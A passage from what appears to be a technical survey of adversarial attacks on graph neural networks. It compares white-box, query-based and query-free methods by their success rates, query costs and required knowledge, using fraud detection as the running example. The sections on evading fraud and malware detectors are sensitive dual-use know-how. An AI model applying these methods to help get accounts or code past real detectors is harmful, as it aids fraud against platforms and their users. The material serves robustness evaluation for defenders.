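White-box evaluation is mainly justified by its use to defenders. Geisler and colleagues call white-box attacks "important and practical from the perspective of a defender" because they measure how a model behaves under the worst changes and whether a defence works. Jin and colleagues accept that attackers lack this access in most real cases, but still recommend the test as a measure of worst-case vulnerability. If a model resists an attacker who knows everything about it, its operator doesn't need to predict how much other attackers will learn.

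Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nettack's results suggest that keeping a model's weights secret gives little protection, because anyone with the data can approximate them. An attacker who had never seen the victim's weights used weights of their own to reduce the victim's accuracy on the targets from 90% to 1%. Zhan and Pei's experiment suggests that hiding which nodes are labelled works better, though doing so protected the model only from an attack that had concentrated its changes around other nodes.

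However, the white-box attacker is hard to defend as a description of an outsider. To get a fraudulent account past a social network's filter, an outsider would need the filter's trained weights, the network's complete list of friendships, the staff's findings on investigated accounts and, in most of these papers, the power to create or delete a friendship between any two users. Ngo and colleagues call full access "a strong but often unrealistic assumption". Geisler and colleagues consider the risk that someone will misuse their method small because it requires perfect knowledge of the graph, the model and the labels.

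The two positions conflict only when someone uses a white-box figure for the wrong purpose. An operator choosing between two models can compare their accuracy under the same white-box attack, provided the attack is strong enough to find each model's weak points. The operator cannot use that accuracy alone to predict how many fraudsters will get through next month, because that also depends on what the fraudsters can see and which accounts they control.

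## What can an attacker do with only the model's answers?

An outsider who can't obtain a model's weights may still see its answers. A fraudster finds out whether the platform has flagged an account, and a customer of a paid prediction service gets an answer for every input. Each request for an answer is called a query. An attacker who can make enough queries needs neither a surrogate model nor the training labels.

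Some services return a score for each class, while others return only the predicted label. Researchers call attacks that use the scores soft-label and attacks that use only the label hard-label. In the earlier averaging example, befriending the user at 0.25 lowers the fraudster's average from 0.60 to 0.513, which is still above the threshold. A fraudster who sees scores learns that the friendship helped and can look for another like it. One who sees only labels gets the answer "fraudulent" before and after, and can't tell whether the friendship helped.

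### RL-S2V: learning which edges to change

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced RL-S2V, an attack that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes a series of choices and gradually learns which ones lead to a reward. Each choice adds or deletes one edge. After a fixed number of changes, the attacker queries the victim model, and the reward is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Earlier changes receive no reward. Because the reward depends only on the predicted label, the method can work without scores. If the model does return scores, the attacker can use the model's loss as the reward instead.

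The program learns a function $Q^*(s,a)$, where the state $s$ is the partly altered graph together with the target, and $a$ is a possible next change. Its value is the final reward the attacker can expect after making that change and choosing as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r_t + \max_{a'} Q^*(s_{t+1}, a').$$

At each step, the attacker makes the change with the highest value. Comparing every possible edge on Cora would mean scoring 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so RL-S2V picks one end of the edge first and then the other, which takes about 5,400 scores. $Q^*$ is a small graph neural network, so it can score nodes in graphs it was not trained on.

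The first victim model counted the connected components, from one to three, in randomly generated graphs. Dai and colleagues could compute the true count, so they could reject any change that altered it. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, against a victim that passes information over four steps, RL-S2V lowered accuracy from 97.5% to 58.7% using only the labels the victim returned. A simple gradient attack with full access to the model lowered it only to 70.5%.

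For node classification, the attacker may delete only one edge, which must be within two links of the target. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN. Finance is a network of one day's transactions on an e-commerce site, with 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards as nodes.

| Network | No attack | Random deletion | Gradient attack | RL-S2V, labels only | Best possible deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
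| Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 63.0% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 71.2% | 70.7% |
| Pubmed | 79.9% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 87.4% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.2% |

RL-S2V comes close to the optimum, but the task is easy. The last column shows the optimum, found by trying every permitted deletion, and an attacker with unlimited queries could do the same without any learning. Reinforcement learning is more useful for attacking new targets. After training on one set of Cora papers, RL-S2V attacked a second set without querying the model about them, and accuracy fell from 80.2% to 75.0%. Random deletions lowered it only to 78.4%.

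Dai and colleagues do not report how many queries RL-S2V needed. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) reports that a successor, ReWatt, had a higher success rate, partly because it better balanced adding and removing edges.

### Fifty queries with scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate a gradient without having the weights. The obvious way is to test each possible link separately, but on Cora that takes about 5,400 queries for every step. Wang, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, need one query per step. Their attacker changes only the target's own links and keeps a list of numbers, one for each node the target could link to or drop. In each round, the attacker

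1. adds a small random vector $u$ to the list,
2. flips the links with the largest entries, up to the budget,
3. queries the model and computes the margin $L$ between the true class and its nearest rival,
4. moves the list in the direction $-L\,u$.

One such step is mostly noise. In theory, the average of the products $L\,u$ over many random vectors points in the direction of the gradient, so the list gradually shifts towards links that lower the margin.

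With five flips and 50 queries per target, this attack misled a GCN on more than 80% of the targets in Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, all of which the model had classified correctly. Wang and colleagues also gave scores to RL-S2V, which needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries to do comparably well. They prove that their method approaches the best choice as queries accumulate, but the proof assumes a convex loss, and they acknowledge that the losses are often not convex.

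### Finding the boundary from labels alone

A label shows which side of the decision boundary an input lies on, but not how far it is from the boundary. Attacks on image classifiers had already used this information. *Sign-OPT* (2019) describes a search for the direction in which the boundary is closest. *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to graph classification, where the model gives one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule or the structure of a computer program.

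The attacker represents a direction as a vector $\Theta$ of length 1 with an entry for every pair of nodes. Moving a distance $\lambda$ in that direction flips each pair for which $\lambda\Theta_{ij} \ge 0.5$. The boundary distance $g(\Theta)$ is the smallest $\lambda$ at which the model's label changes. The attacker finds it by binary search between two distances at which the model gives different labels.

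The shortest distance doesn't always mean the fewest edges. Suppose there are only two pairs and the boundary lies at distance 0.71 in two different directions. In the direction $(0.87, 0.50)$, the entries at the boundary are about 0.61 and 0.35, so only one pair flips. In the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ both entries are 0.5, and both pairs flip. Mu and colleagues therefore minimise

$$p(\Theta) = \sum_{i<j} \text{clip}\left(g(\Theta)\,\Theta_{ij} - 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\right),$$

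which adds up how far the entries exceed the threshold.

Computing $p$ takes a series of queries, but to improve a direction the attacker only needs to know whether a small random nudge makes $p$ larger or smaller, which takes one query. The attacker computes, without querying, the point along the nudged direction at which the sum equals the old value of $p$, and then submits the graph at that point. If the model's label has changed, the boundary is closer in the new direction, so the nudge made $p$ smaller; otherwise it made $p$ larger. The attacker averages the results of 100 such nudges into an estimated gradient and uses it to update the direction. On IMDB, a set of small social networks, this comparison reduced the number of queries to 13.9% of what the attack needed without it.

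The search must also start from a graph that the model mislabels. To find one, Mu and colleagues group the nodes into clusters and try random flips, first within single clusters, then between pairs of clusters, and finally across the whole graph. Finding this graph took between 175 and 437 queries on average, depending on the dataset.

The complete attack averaged 1,621 queries per graph on COIL (graphs made from images), 1,800 on IMDB and 1,822 on NCI1 (molecules). With a budget of 20%, it succeeded on 91.5% of the COIL graphs, compared with 9.25% for random flips given the same number of queries. With a budget of 15%, it succeeded on 72% of the IMDB graphs, while RL-S2V, which had been tuned to use a similar number of queries, stayed below 40%. With a budget of 10%, it succeeded on about 92% of the NCI1 graphs, compared with about 75% for RL-S2V.

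Those budgets allow more changes than their percentages suggest. Mu and colleagues describe them as shares of a graph's edges, but their formula divides by the number of node pairs. An average NCI1 molecule has about 30 atoms, which form 435 pairs, but only 32 bonds. A 10% budget therefore permits 43 flips, more than the molecule has bonds. With the 20% budget, the attack added about 13 bonds to a molecule on average and removed one. A molecule altered that much is a different molecule, so the model's new answer may not be a mistake. The COIL result is more convincing because the attack changed an average of only 4.3 edges in graphs with about 54.

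On a social network, an attacker who cannot change other people's friendships may still be able to register new accounts. The survey describes NIPA, a reinforcement-learning attack that injects nodes in this way and works better in sparser networks. The boundary search can also be adapted to inject nodes, with one vector entry for each link a new node could make. For one node added to Cora, that is 2,708 entries instead of 3.7 million. Mu and colleagues preferred to change edges because the effect of an injected node depends heavily on where it attaches, and because injection can add edges but not delete them.

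### EvA: breeding sets of edges

EvA, a genetic algorithm by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, keeps many complete solutions and generates better ones from them, whereas reinforcement learning and boundary search both build one solution step by step. EvA lowers a trained model's accuracy over a set of nodes in a single graph.

EvA numbers every possible pair of nodes. A candidate attack is a list of these numbers, one for each flip in the budget. Cora-ML has 3,946,645 pairs, so a candidate with a budget of four might be $(12,\ 480,\ 7311,\ 90)$. Storing only the flips keeps memory use proportional to the budget, and no candidate can exceed the budget.

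The first candidates are random, except that each edge must touch a node under attack. EvA applies each one to the graph, runs the model, and records the accuracy over the attacked nodes. It then produces a new generation:

- **Selection.** EvA draws two candidates at random and keeps the one that leaves the model less accurate as a parent.
- **Crossover.** It cuts two parents at the same places and joins alternate pieces. Cutting the candidate above and $(55,\ 8,\ 2046,\ 613)$ in the middle gives $(12,\ 480,\ 2046,\ 613)$. The standard setting makes 30 cuts.
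- **Mutation.** It replaces each entry with probability 1%. The new edge must touch an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly, so EvA spends fewer changes on nodes it has already flipped.

EvA only has to rank the candidates at each step, so it can compare accuracies directly instead of using the smooth loss that a gradient attack needs. Ranking by accuracy accounts for most of EvA's strength. With 5% of edges changed on Cora-ML, a basic version that ranked candidates by cross-entropy left a GCN 78.9% accurate. Ranking them by accuracy lowered this to 54.0%, and adding the targeted mutation lowered it to 53.0%. Dai and colleagues used a genetic algorithm as a baseline in 2018, but it ranked candidates by the model's loss. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues rebuilt that baseline in their own faster framework, it lowered accuracy only to 72.5%.

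The advantage disappears when the target is a single node, because accuracy can then only be 0 or 1 and all failed candidates get the same value. In that case EvA uses a margin loss, which requires the model's scores. For larger sets, computing accuracy still requires the true labels of the attacked nodes, though an attacker could substitute the model's original predictions.

EvA's additional drop of about 11% is an average over experiments, measured mainly against PR-BCD. In inductive tests on Cora-ML, the GCN's clean accuracy was 81.1%. PR-BCD lowered it to 66.5% with 5% of edges changed and to 58.5% with 10%, while EvA lowered it to 53.0% and 42.0%. In a transductive test on the same network, the results of EvA and two rival attacks were within about two percentage points of one another at budgets of 15% and 20%. PR-BCD did better than EvA when the attacker could change only one edge.

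PR-BCD uses the model's weights and EvA doesn't, but an attacker who has the weights can also run EvA. The GCN's worst-case accuracy at the 10% budget is therefore 42.0% or lower, and a defender who relied on PR-BCD would have overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by at least 16 points. There is also no reason to think EvA found the worst case. It kept improving when Akhondzadeh and colleagues gave it larger populations and more generations, while PR-BCD barely benefited from extra computation.

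### What the queries would cost

EvA's standard settings are 1,024 candidates and 500 generations, so the model must classify about 512,000 altered graphs. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that running the model this many times can be unrealistic for an attacker. A defender testing their own model needs only the computing time.

| Attack | Task | Answers needed | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
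| RL-S2V | one node, one deletion, Cora | labels | accuracy 81.0% → 71.2% | not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | one node, five flips, citation networks | scores | over 80% of targets misled | 50 per target |
| Mu and colleagues | whole small graphs | labels | 72% to 92% of graphs misled | 1,621 to 1,822 per graph |
| EvA | many nodes, 5% of edges, Cora-ML | labels | accuracy 81.1% → 53.0% | about 512,000 per attack |

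At one query a minute, 50 queries take less than an hour, 1,800 take 30 hours, and 512,000 take nearly a year. If a platform reassesses its accounts only once a day, the same queries take seven weeks, five years and 1,400 years. Cost is another limit because prediction services often charge by the query, as Mu and colleagues point out.

Who holds the graph also matters. In graph classification, the attacker can own the whole input. A malware writer can alter a program on their own computer, submit each version to a detector, and release only the one that passes. This doesn't change anyone else's data, so 1,800 queries are at least conceivable if the detector accepts them. In node classification on a social network, the operator holds the graph that the model reads. To find out how the model would classify an account with five different friends, the attacker has to change the friends and wait.

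Even the attack that needs the fewest queries then becomes conspicuous. Each query in Wang and colleagues' method may undo five link changes and make five others, so 50 queries can involve as many as 495 changes to one account, although the finished attack contains only five. Dai and colleagues limited the size of their attacks because adding or deleting many friends in a short time can look suspicious, but their limit applies to the final graph, not to the trials that led to it. For EvA, each of the half a million candidates would be a different set of edits across the network. An attacker could try them only with a private copy of the model or through a service that accepts whole graphs as input.

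A boundary search deliberately submits inputs on both sides of the boundary, so on a platform that suspends fraudulent accounts, an answer of "fraudulent" could end the search. An operator could also look for long runs of nearly identical submissions. The detector that Mu and colleagues tested examines only one graph at a time. On COIL, with the 20% budget, 47.5% of the altered graphs got past it, but this is little evidence of whether an operator would notice the 1,600 queries used to produce each one.

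An attacker could avoid some of this exposure by experimenting on disposable accounts. In the Cora test where RL-S2V attacked new papers without further queries, it was about half as effective as the best possible deletions, which suggests that what it learns on one set of targets carries over in part to another. But the attacker still has to make the training queries, and both sets of papers came from the same network and were classified by the same model.

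## What can an attacker do with the graph but no answers from the model?

Many social networks let outsiders see who is friends with whom but don't reveal which accounts their models have flagged. Without those answers, an attacker can't estimate gradients from queries or check whether a change has worked. But they can still tell from the graph whose data will reach whom, because a GNN mixes each node's data with its neighbours' whatever weights training produces. Researchers call an attack query-free if it never uses the victim model's outputs.

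### Scoring nodes by random walks

Ma and colleagues studied an attacker who gets no answers from the model and can change very little. The attacker may alter at most $r$ nodes, each with a degree of at most $m$, because someone who runs a few bot accounts can't rewrite a celebrity's profile. In the experiments, $r$ was 1% of the nodes, or 27 papers on Cora, and $m$ excluded roughly the best-connected 10%, 20% or 30% of nodes. The attacker leaves the edges alone and, once the model is trained, adds the same small vector $\epsilon$ to the features of every chosen node. The only remaining decision is which nodes to choose.

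The analysis uses the averaging GCN from the fraud example, now with $L$ layers. One round of averaging multiplies the features by a matrix $M$, where $M_{ij} = 1/d_i$ if $j$ is node $i$ itself or one of its neighbours, and 0 otherwise. The same matrix describes a random walk that, at each step, stays at node $i$ or moves to one of its neighbours, with all options equally likely. The entry $[M^L]_{ji}$ is the probability that a walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$.

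The attacker wants to raise the total loss $\sum_j \ell_j$, where $\ell_j = \max_k H_{jk} - H_{jy_j}$ is the model's highest score for node $j$ minus its score for the true class $y_j$. The loss $\ell_j$ is zero if the model classifies node $j$ correctly and positive otherwise.

1. To a first approximation, adding $\epsilon$ to the features of node $i$ changes the total loss by $\Delta_i \approx \sum_j a_j^T \frac{\partial H_j}{\partial X_i}\epsilon$, where $a_j = \partial \ell_j / \partial H_j$.
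2. The ReLUs switch off some of the paths along which data travels through the network. Suppose every path is active with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the others. The expected value of $\partial H_j / \partial X_i$ is then $\rho\,[M^L]_{ji}\,W$, where $W$ is the product of the weight matrices.
3. If the model misclassifies node $j$, the vector $a_j$ has a 1 for the predicted class and a −1 for the true class. Otherwise it is all zeros. Suppose that every node has the same chance of belonging to each class, and that the model is equally likely to mistake one class for another at every node. The expected value of $a_j$ is then the same vector $c$ for all nodes.
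4. Putting these together gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] = \left(\rho\, c^T W \epsilon\right)\sum_j [M^L]_{ji} = C \sum_j [M^L]_{ji}.$$

The constant $C$ depends on the model but is the same for every node, so an attacker who doesn't know it can still rank the nodes by the column sums of $M^L$, as long as $C$ is positive. Ma and colleagues call this strategy RWCS, for random walk column sum, and note its similarity to PageRank, the random-walk score best known for ranking web pages.

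Take three nodes in a row, each linked to the next, and a two-layer model. The degrees, counting self-links, are 2, 3 and 2, and

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \\ 0 & 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5/12 & 5/12 & 1/6 \\ 5/18 & 4/9 & 5/18 \\ 1/6 & 5/12 & 5/12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns sum to about 0.86, 1.28 and 0.86, so altering the middle node should raise the loss about one and a half times as much as altering an end node. As $L$ grows, the score of a node in a connected graph approaches its degree divided by the average degree, so RWCS ranks nodes by degree when walks are long. The limits here are 6/7, 9/7 and 6/7, and the scores are already close to them.

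Under the strong assumptions in step 3, a node with two links is no more error-prone than a node with fifty. For each class, the vector $c$ gives the share of nodes that the model assigns to that class minus the share that belongs to it. If the model predicts every class exactly as often as it occurs, $C$ is zero and the formula cannot produce a ranking.

### More loss without more mistakes

When Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer with increasing values of $\epsilon$, RWCS raised the loss almost linearly, but the fall in accuracy soon levelled off. This may be partly because the derivation sets $a_j$ to zero for every correctly classified node. All of the predicted increase in loss therefore comes from nodes that the model already gets wrong, and raising the loss on those nodes doesn't reduce accuracy.

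Ma and colleagues give another reason, that altering different nodes can mislead many of the same targets. For example, altering node A might mislead targets 1 to 5, altering B might mislead targets 2 to 6, and altering C might mislead targets 7 to 9. If an attacker scores each node separately and may alter two, they pick A and B, which together mislead six targets, although A and C would mislead eight.

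A quantity with such diminishing returns is called submodular, meaning that adding a node to a set helps no more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. For submodular quantities, picking the best remaining node at each step comes within a guaranteed factor of the optimum. Ma and colleagues prove that the misclassification rate is approximately submodular, but only if $\epsilon is strong enough that altering a single node would have misled more than $r/(r+1)$ of the misled targets. For the $r = 27$ nodes altered in Cora, that share is 96%.

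Their corrected strategy, GC-RWCS, chooses nodes greedily:

1. For each target $j$, mark the 30 nodes with the largest nonzero values of $[M^L]_{ji}$ as able to mislead it.
2. Choose the permitted node that can mislead the most targets.
3. Stop counting those targets, on the assumption that the model now gets them wrong.
4. Rule out the chosen node's neighbours, which probably reach similar targets, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

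In the small example, this picks A and then C. On Citeseer, with a large $\epsilon$, GC-RWCS lowered accuracy more than any of the other strategies but raised the loss the least.

### Strong against one model, weak against another

The table gives accuracy on two citation networks after the attacker altered 1% of the nodes. The attacker could not alter the best-connected 10%. JKNetConcat is a seven-layer jumping knowledge network, which joins the outputs of all its layers before making a prediction. The GCN has two layers.

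| Nodes altered | Cora, GCN | Cora, JKNetConcat | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JKNetConcat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 86.2% | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| Random | 81.3% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 60.8% |
| Highest degree | 78.2% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| RWCS | 79.5% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 60.8% |
| GC-RWCS | 78.5% | 52.7% | 65.1% | 46.6% |

On Cora, GC-RWCS lowered JKNetConcat's accuracy by 33.5 points but the GCN's by only 7.1. Picking the permitted nodes with the most links worked just as well against the GCN. Against JKNetConcat, RWCS without the correction did no better than picking nodes at random.

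Depth probably explains part of the contrast between the models. In a seven-layer model, altered data can reach nodes seven links away, compared with two in the GCN, so 27 altered papers affect far more predictions. The attacker doesn't need to know the depth. Ma and colleagues used walks of four steps against both models, and other lengths from three to seven typically changed the accuracy by less than two points. GC-RWCS also reduced the accuracy of a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, from 87.8% to 58.1% on Cora.

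Choosing nodes at random uses nothing from the graph, yet it lowered JKNetConcat's accuracy by 17.4 points, more than half the drop GC-RWCS caused. That damage comes from $\epsilon$ alone, so the attack's effect depends heavily on how the attacker obtains $\epsilon$.

### Domain knowledge, simulated with gradients

In these experiments, Ma and colleagues computed $\epsilon$ from the victim model. For each feature, they added up the gradient of the loss over all nodes. They kept the 2% of features with the largest totals (28 on Cora) and moved each by 1 in the direction that raised the loss. This requires the model's weights and the nodes' true labels, neither of which the attacker is supposed to have.

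They defend the step as simulating domain knowledge. A real attacker would understand the task and could guess which features matter, as a spammer knows which words look like spam, but the individual features in these datasets have no meaning on which to base such a guess. They also stress that they took only a short list of features and a direction for each from the gradients, averaged over the whole graph and identical for every altered node.

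A NeurIPS reviewer of Ma and colleagues' paper still objected that the method is "not truly black-box". The objection seems right for the main results. A spammer may know some telltale words, but the experiment gave the attacker the 28 words to which this model was most sensitive overall, and the direction in which to change each one. The attack can also produce feature values that no real paper could have. Cora's features record whether a word appears in a paper as 0 or 1, so adding or subtracting 1 can give 2 or −1.

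Ma and colleagues ran one test without gradients. They generated two artificial networks of 3,000 nodes with ten features each, and computed every node's label from its own and its neighbours' features by a known rule. The attacker knew a couple of the most important features in the rule and nothing about the trained GCN. On one network, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 74.0% when the attacker chose nodes with GC-RWCS, and to 79.3% when it chose them at random. On the other, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 77.5% with GC-RWCS and to 77.4% when the attacker chose nodes by degree. An attacker with domain knowledge can therefore do some damage, but in this test it was modest, and the choice of nodes hardly mattered beyond picking well-connected ones.

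Another reviewer doubted that the assumption about equally active paths holds in practice and found many of the gains over the simpler strategies minor. The reviewer also asked why the attack was weaker against the GCN and why the comparison left out recent attacks. Ma and colleagues replied to the last question that no existing attack could work under such tight restrictions.

### Influence maximisation

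Two of the three researchers returned to the problem a year later. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) replaced the rules of thumb in GC-RWCS with a direct calculation of expected mistakes. Influence maximisation means choosing a few people in a network to receive a message so that it spreads as widely as possible. In a common version, the linear threshold model, a person adopts the message once the combined influence of their contacts passes a personal threshold.

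Misclassification fits the same description. Under the assumption about equally active paths, altering the set $S$ of nodes misleads target $j$ when

$$\sum_{i \in S} [M^L]_{ji} > \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{\text{score of the true class} - \text{score of the rival class}}{(W_{\text{rival}} - W_{\text{true}})^T\epsilon}.$$

The left side is the influence of the altered nodes on the target, which the attacker can compute from the graph. The threshold $\theta_j$ is high if the model is confident about node $j$ or if $\epsilon$ does little to favour the rival class. The attacker can't compute this threshold without the model. Even if the attacker knew every threshold, finding the best set would be NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known.

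Ma, Deng and Mei treat the thresholds as random numbers and maximise the expected number of misled targets. If each $\theta_j$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between $-b$ and $a$, that number is

$$h(S) = \frac{1}{a+b}\sum_j \left(\min\Big(\sum_{i \in S}[M^L]_{ji},\ a\Big) + b\right).$$

The minimum caps how much any one target can add to the score. In the three-node example with $a = 0.4$, the middle node's influence on the three targets is 0.42, 0.44 and 0.42. All three values exceed the cap, so altering an end node as well adds nothing. Under RWCS, the end node would have added another 0.86. The function $h$ is exactly submodular, so by a classic result a greedy search reaches at least 63% of its maximum. The same holds if the thresholds follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

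Both versions lowered the accuracy of GCN, GAT and JKNet significantly more than the baseline strategies. However, they optimise only an expectation under made-up thresholds, and like the earlier method they rely on the attacker's domain knowledge to choose $\epsilon$.

*GAIM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) removed that dependence by choosing the nodes and computing their feature changes together. The attacker trains a surrogate without ReLUs, like the one in Nettack. For each permitted node $i$ and each node $j$ close to it, the attacker looks for the change to $i$'s features that moves $j$ furthest towards another class. Because the surrogate is linear, this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Node $i$'s score is the largest number of nearby nodes that changes to $i$ could push into the same wrong class. The attacker then merges those changes into one and alters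 the nodes with the highest scores.

Requiring a single wrong class keeps the merged changes from working against one another. It also lets the attacker choose the class, so a fraudster could try to get as many accounts as possible classified as ordinary. But the surrogate is a classifier trained on the target graph, and training a classifier ordinarily requires labels. Yang and colleagues describe their setting as "strict black-box", although using training labels would make the attack grey-box.

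### Disturbing the filter

In a linear GCN, the scores are $\hat{A}^L X W$, where $\hat{A}^L$ acts as a graph filter that takes one value per node and smooths the values over the graph. An attacker who has no labels and doesn't know $W$ can still look for edge changes that alter this filter as much as possible, in the hope that this also changes the predictions.

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*, showed that many graph models have a filter of this kind and designed GF-Attack, which attacks the filter without using labels or predictions. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Blindfolded Attackers Still Threatening*, defined a generic filter to represent several families of models. They measured an attack by how much it changes this filter and used approximations to find the edges that change it most. In their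 "strict black-box" setting, the attacker knows nothing about the victim model and may not query it.

Macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, fell by 6.4% in node classification and by 29.5% in graph classification. The averaging example suggests why the drop in node classification was small. When a fraudster with two friends adds a third, each existing weight in the fraudster's average drops from 1/3 to 1/4, and the new friend gets 1/4. The filter changes in the same way whether the new friend has the value 0.1, which hides the fraudster, or 0.9, which doesn't. The size of the change to the filter indicates how much the predictions could move, but not whether the predicted classes will change.

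Zhan and Pei's BBGA replaces the labels with clusters and gets some of this missing direction from the node features. They describe it as the first untargeted attack on edges that needs no queries.

### Blackknife: seeing only the targets' own links

All these attackers see the whole graph, or at least large parts of it. The attacker in *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sees only the links of the nodes under attack. The paper studies heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of nodes and links. IMDB, for example, links films to actors and directors, and the model predicts each film's genre.

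For every target, the attacker sees:

- the target's own links and the nodes at their other ends, but none of those nodes' further links;
- the target's true label;
- the features of the target, of its neighbours, and of a list of nodes to which it could be linked.

The attacker combines these fragments into one graph and trains a surrogate on it. They then choose changes by projected gradient descent on fractional edges, much as in the white-box attack described earlier. Each change swaps one of the target's links for another of the same type, so the target keeps the same number of links of each type. Additional terms in the objective favour swaps that are hard for a detector to spot. The attacker applies the changes after the victim has been trained and never sees the victim's outputs.

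The table shows how many targets HGT, a transformer for heterogeneous graphs, classified correctly before the attack but misclassified after three swaps per target. ACM is a network of papers and DBLP is a network of authors. HGAttack and GHAttack, two earlier attacks on such graphs, could make six separate edge changes and had access to more of the graph. The first column follows from the lead over random swaps that Gao and colleagues report for Blackknife.

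| Network | Random swaps | RL-S2V | HGAttack | GHAttack | Blackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | about 32% | 10% | 41% | 24% | 84% |
| DBLP | about 41% | 48% | 32% | 59% | 69% |
| IMDB | about 39% | 19% | 24% | 50% | 63% |

Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons, which covered five victim models, three networks and three budgets. Three of the four exceptions involved the model SeHGNN on the ACM network. With the largest budget, HGAttack misled SeHGNN on 95% of the targets there, compared with 76% for Blackknife.

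The comparison makes Blackknife look somewhat better than it is, because on each network at least one of the three rival attacks did worse than random swaps. The budget is also generous, since a film in IMDB has only about four links and three swaps can replace most of its cast and crew. Even so, Blackknife beat random swaps by 24 to 53 points, which shows that a surrogate trained on fragments can usefully guide an attack. A separate test by Gao and colleagues helps explain this. A classifier given only each node's immediate surroundings correctly classified 92% of the test nodes on ACM, 79% on DBLP and 56% on IMDB.

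Blackknife needs more labels than you might expect, given the attacker's narrow view of the graph. Fraudsters know the true labels of their own accounts, but those labels are all "fraudulent", and a surrogate can't learn to separate classes from examples of only one class. In the experiments, the attacker had the true labels of a random 10% of all papers, authors or films. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a batch of labelled targets and may not suit an attacker who can observe only a few.

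The list of possible new neighbours also contains hidden information, because making it requires comparing the features of every node of the right type with those of the target's existing neighbours. For each target, the list held the closest 5% of these nodes.

### SepAttack: half graph, half model

*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* makes explicit how much of an attack on features the graph can supply. If the ReLUs are left out, a change $\Delta X$ to the features changes the scores by $\hat{A}^L\,\Delta X\,W$. The attacker wants this result to be as large as possible while the squared changes to all features add up to at most $\gamma$. The optimal change is

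$$\Delta X^* = \sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{v}{\|v\|}\;w_1^T, \qquad v_i = \sqrt{d_i}.$$

This matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same vector, $w_1$. Each node's features change by $w_1$ scaled by the square root of the node's degree.

The degrees enter because of the way the GCN weights its neighbours. If every node $j$ holds the value $\sqrt{d_j}$, then node $i$ receives

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\sqrt{d_j} = \frac{d_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} = \sqrt{d_i},$$

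where the sum runs over $i$ and its neighbours. This pattern passes through any number of layers without shrinking, and no pattern can grow. On the three-node path, the formula gives the nodes 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 of the budget, almost exactly in proportion to their RWCS scores.

The vector $w_1$ is the combination of features that the model's weights amplify most. It depends only on the weights, just as $v$ depends only on the degrees, and this is the separation in the paper's title. The resulting attack, SepAttack, needs the weights but no gradients, and the paper lists it as white-box. Neither vector works well alone. On graphs with continuous features, replacing either with a random vector cut the damage by a factor of four to five. On graphs with 0/1 features, doing so left the attack no better than a random one.

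An attacker without the victim's weights can take $w_1$ from a GCN they train themselves. On two networks with continuous features, changes that SepAttack designed on one GCN lowered the accuracy of four other kinds of model by 97% to 104% as much as they lowered that GCN's. Gradient attacks transferred about as well on these networks, so the result isn't specific to SepAttack. With 0/1 features, SepAttack's figure dropped to between 21% and 69%, because the models no longer shared $w_1$. Training the attacker's GCN also requires labels, so this is a grey-box attack.

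The formula's main advantage is speed. On Cora, a variant aimed at single nodes changed up to five features per target and made the model misclassify 23.0% of the targets, taking about 5 milliseconds per target. Nettack made it misclassify 19.5% and took 352 milliseconds per target. In an untargeted attack on Cora-ML, SepAttack lowered the GCN's accuracy by 57.4 percentage points, while projected gradient descent with the same budget lowered it by 76.2.

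SepAttack also tries the change with both signs and keeps the more harmful one, which takes two runs of the model. An attacker who controls only some nodes can apply the same scaling to just those nodes, though the paper doesn't prove that this is the best way to use them.

### What each attacker has to see

| Attack | Links | Features | Labels | From a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWCS, GC-RWCS | the whole graph | which ones matter, and in which direction | none | nothing in principle; averaged gradients in the main experiments |
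| Influence maximisation | the whole graph | which ones matter, and in which direction | none | nothing in principle |
| GAIM | the whole graph | all | enough to train a surrogate | the surrogate's weights |
| BBGA | the whole graph | all | none | the surrogate's gradients |
| Xu, Sun and colleagues | the whole graph | none for the filter | none | nothing |
| Blackknife | the targets' own links | targets, neighbours and possible new neighbours | those of all targets | the surrogate's gradients |
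| SepAttack | the degree of every node | current values, if they are 0 or 1 | none with the victim's weights; otherwise enough to train a stand-in | weights, and two runs to choose the sign |

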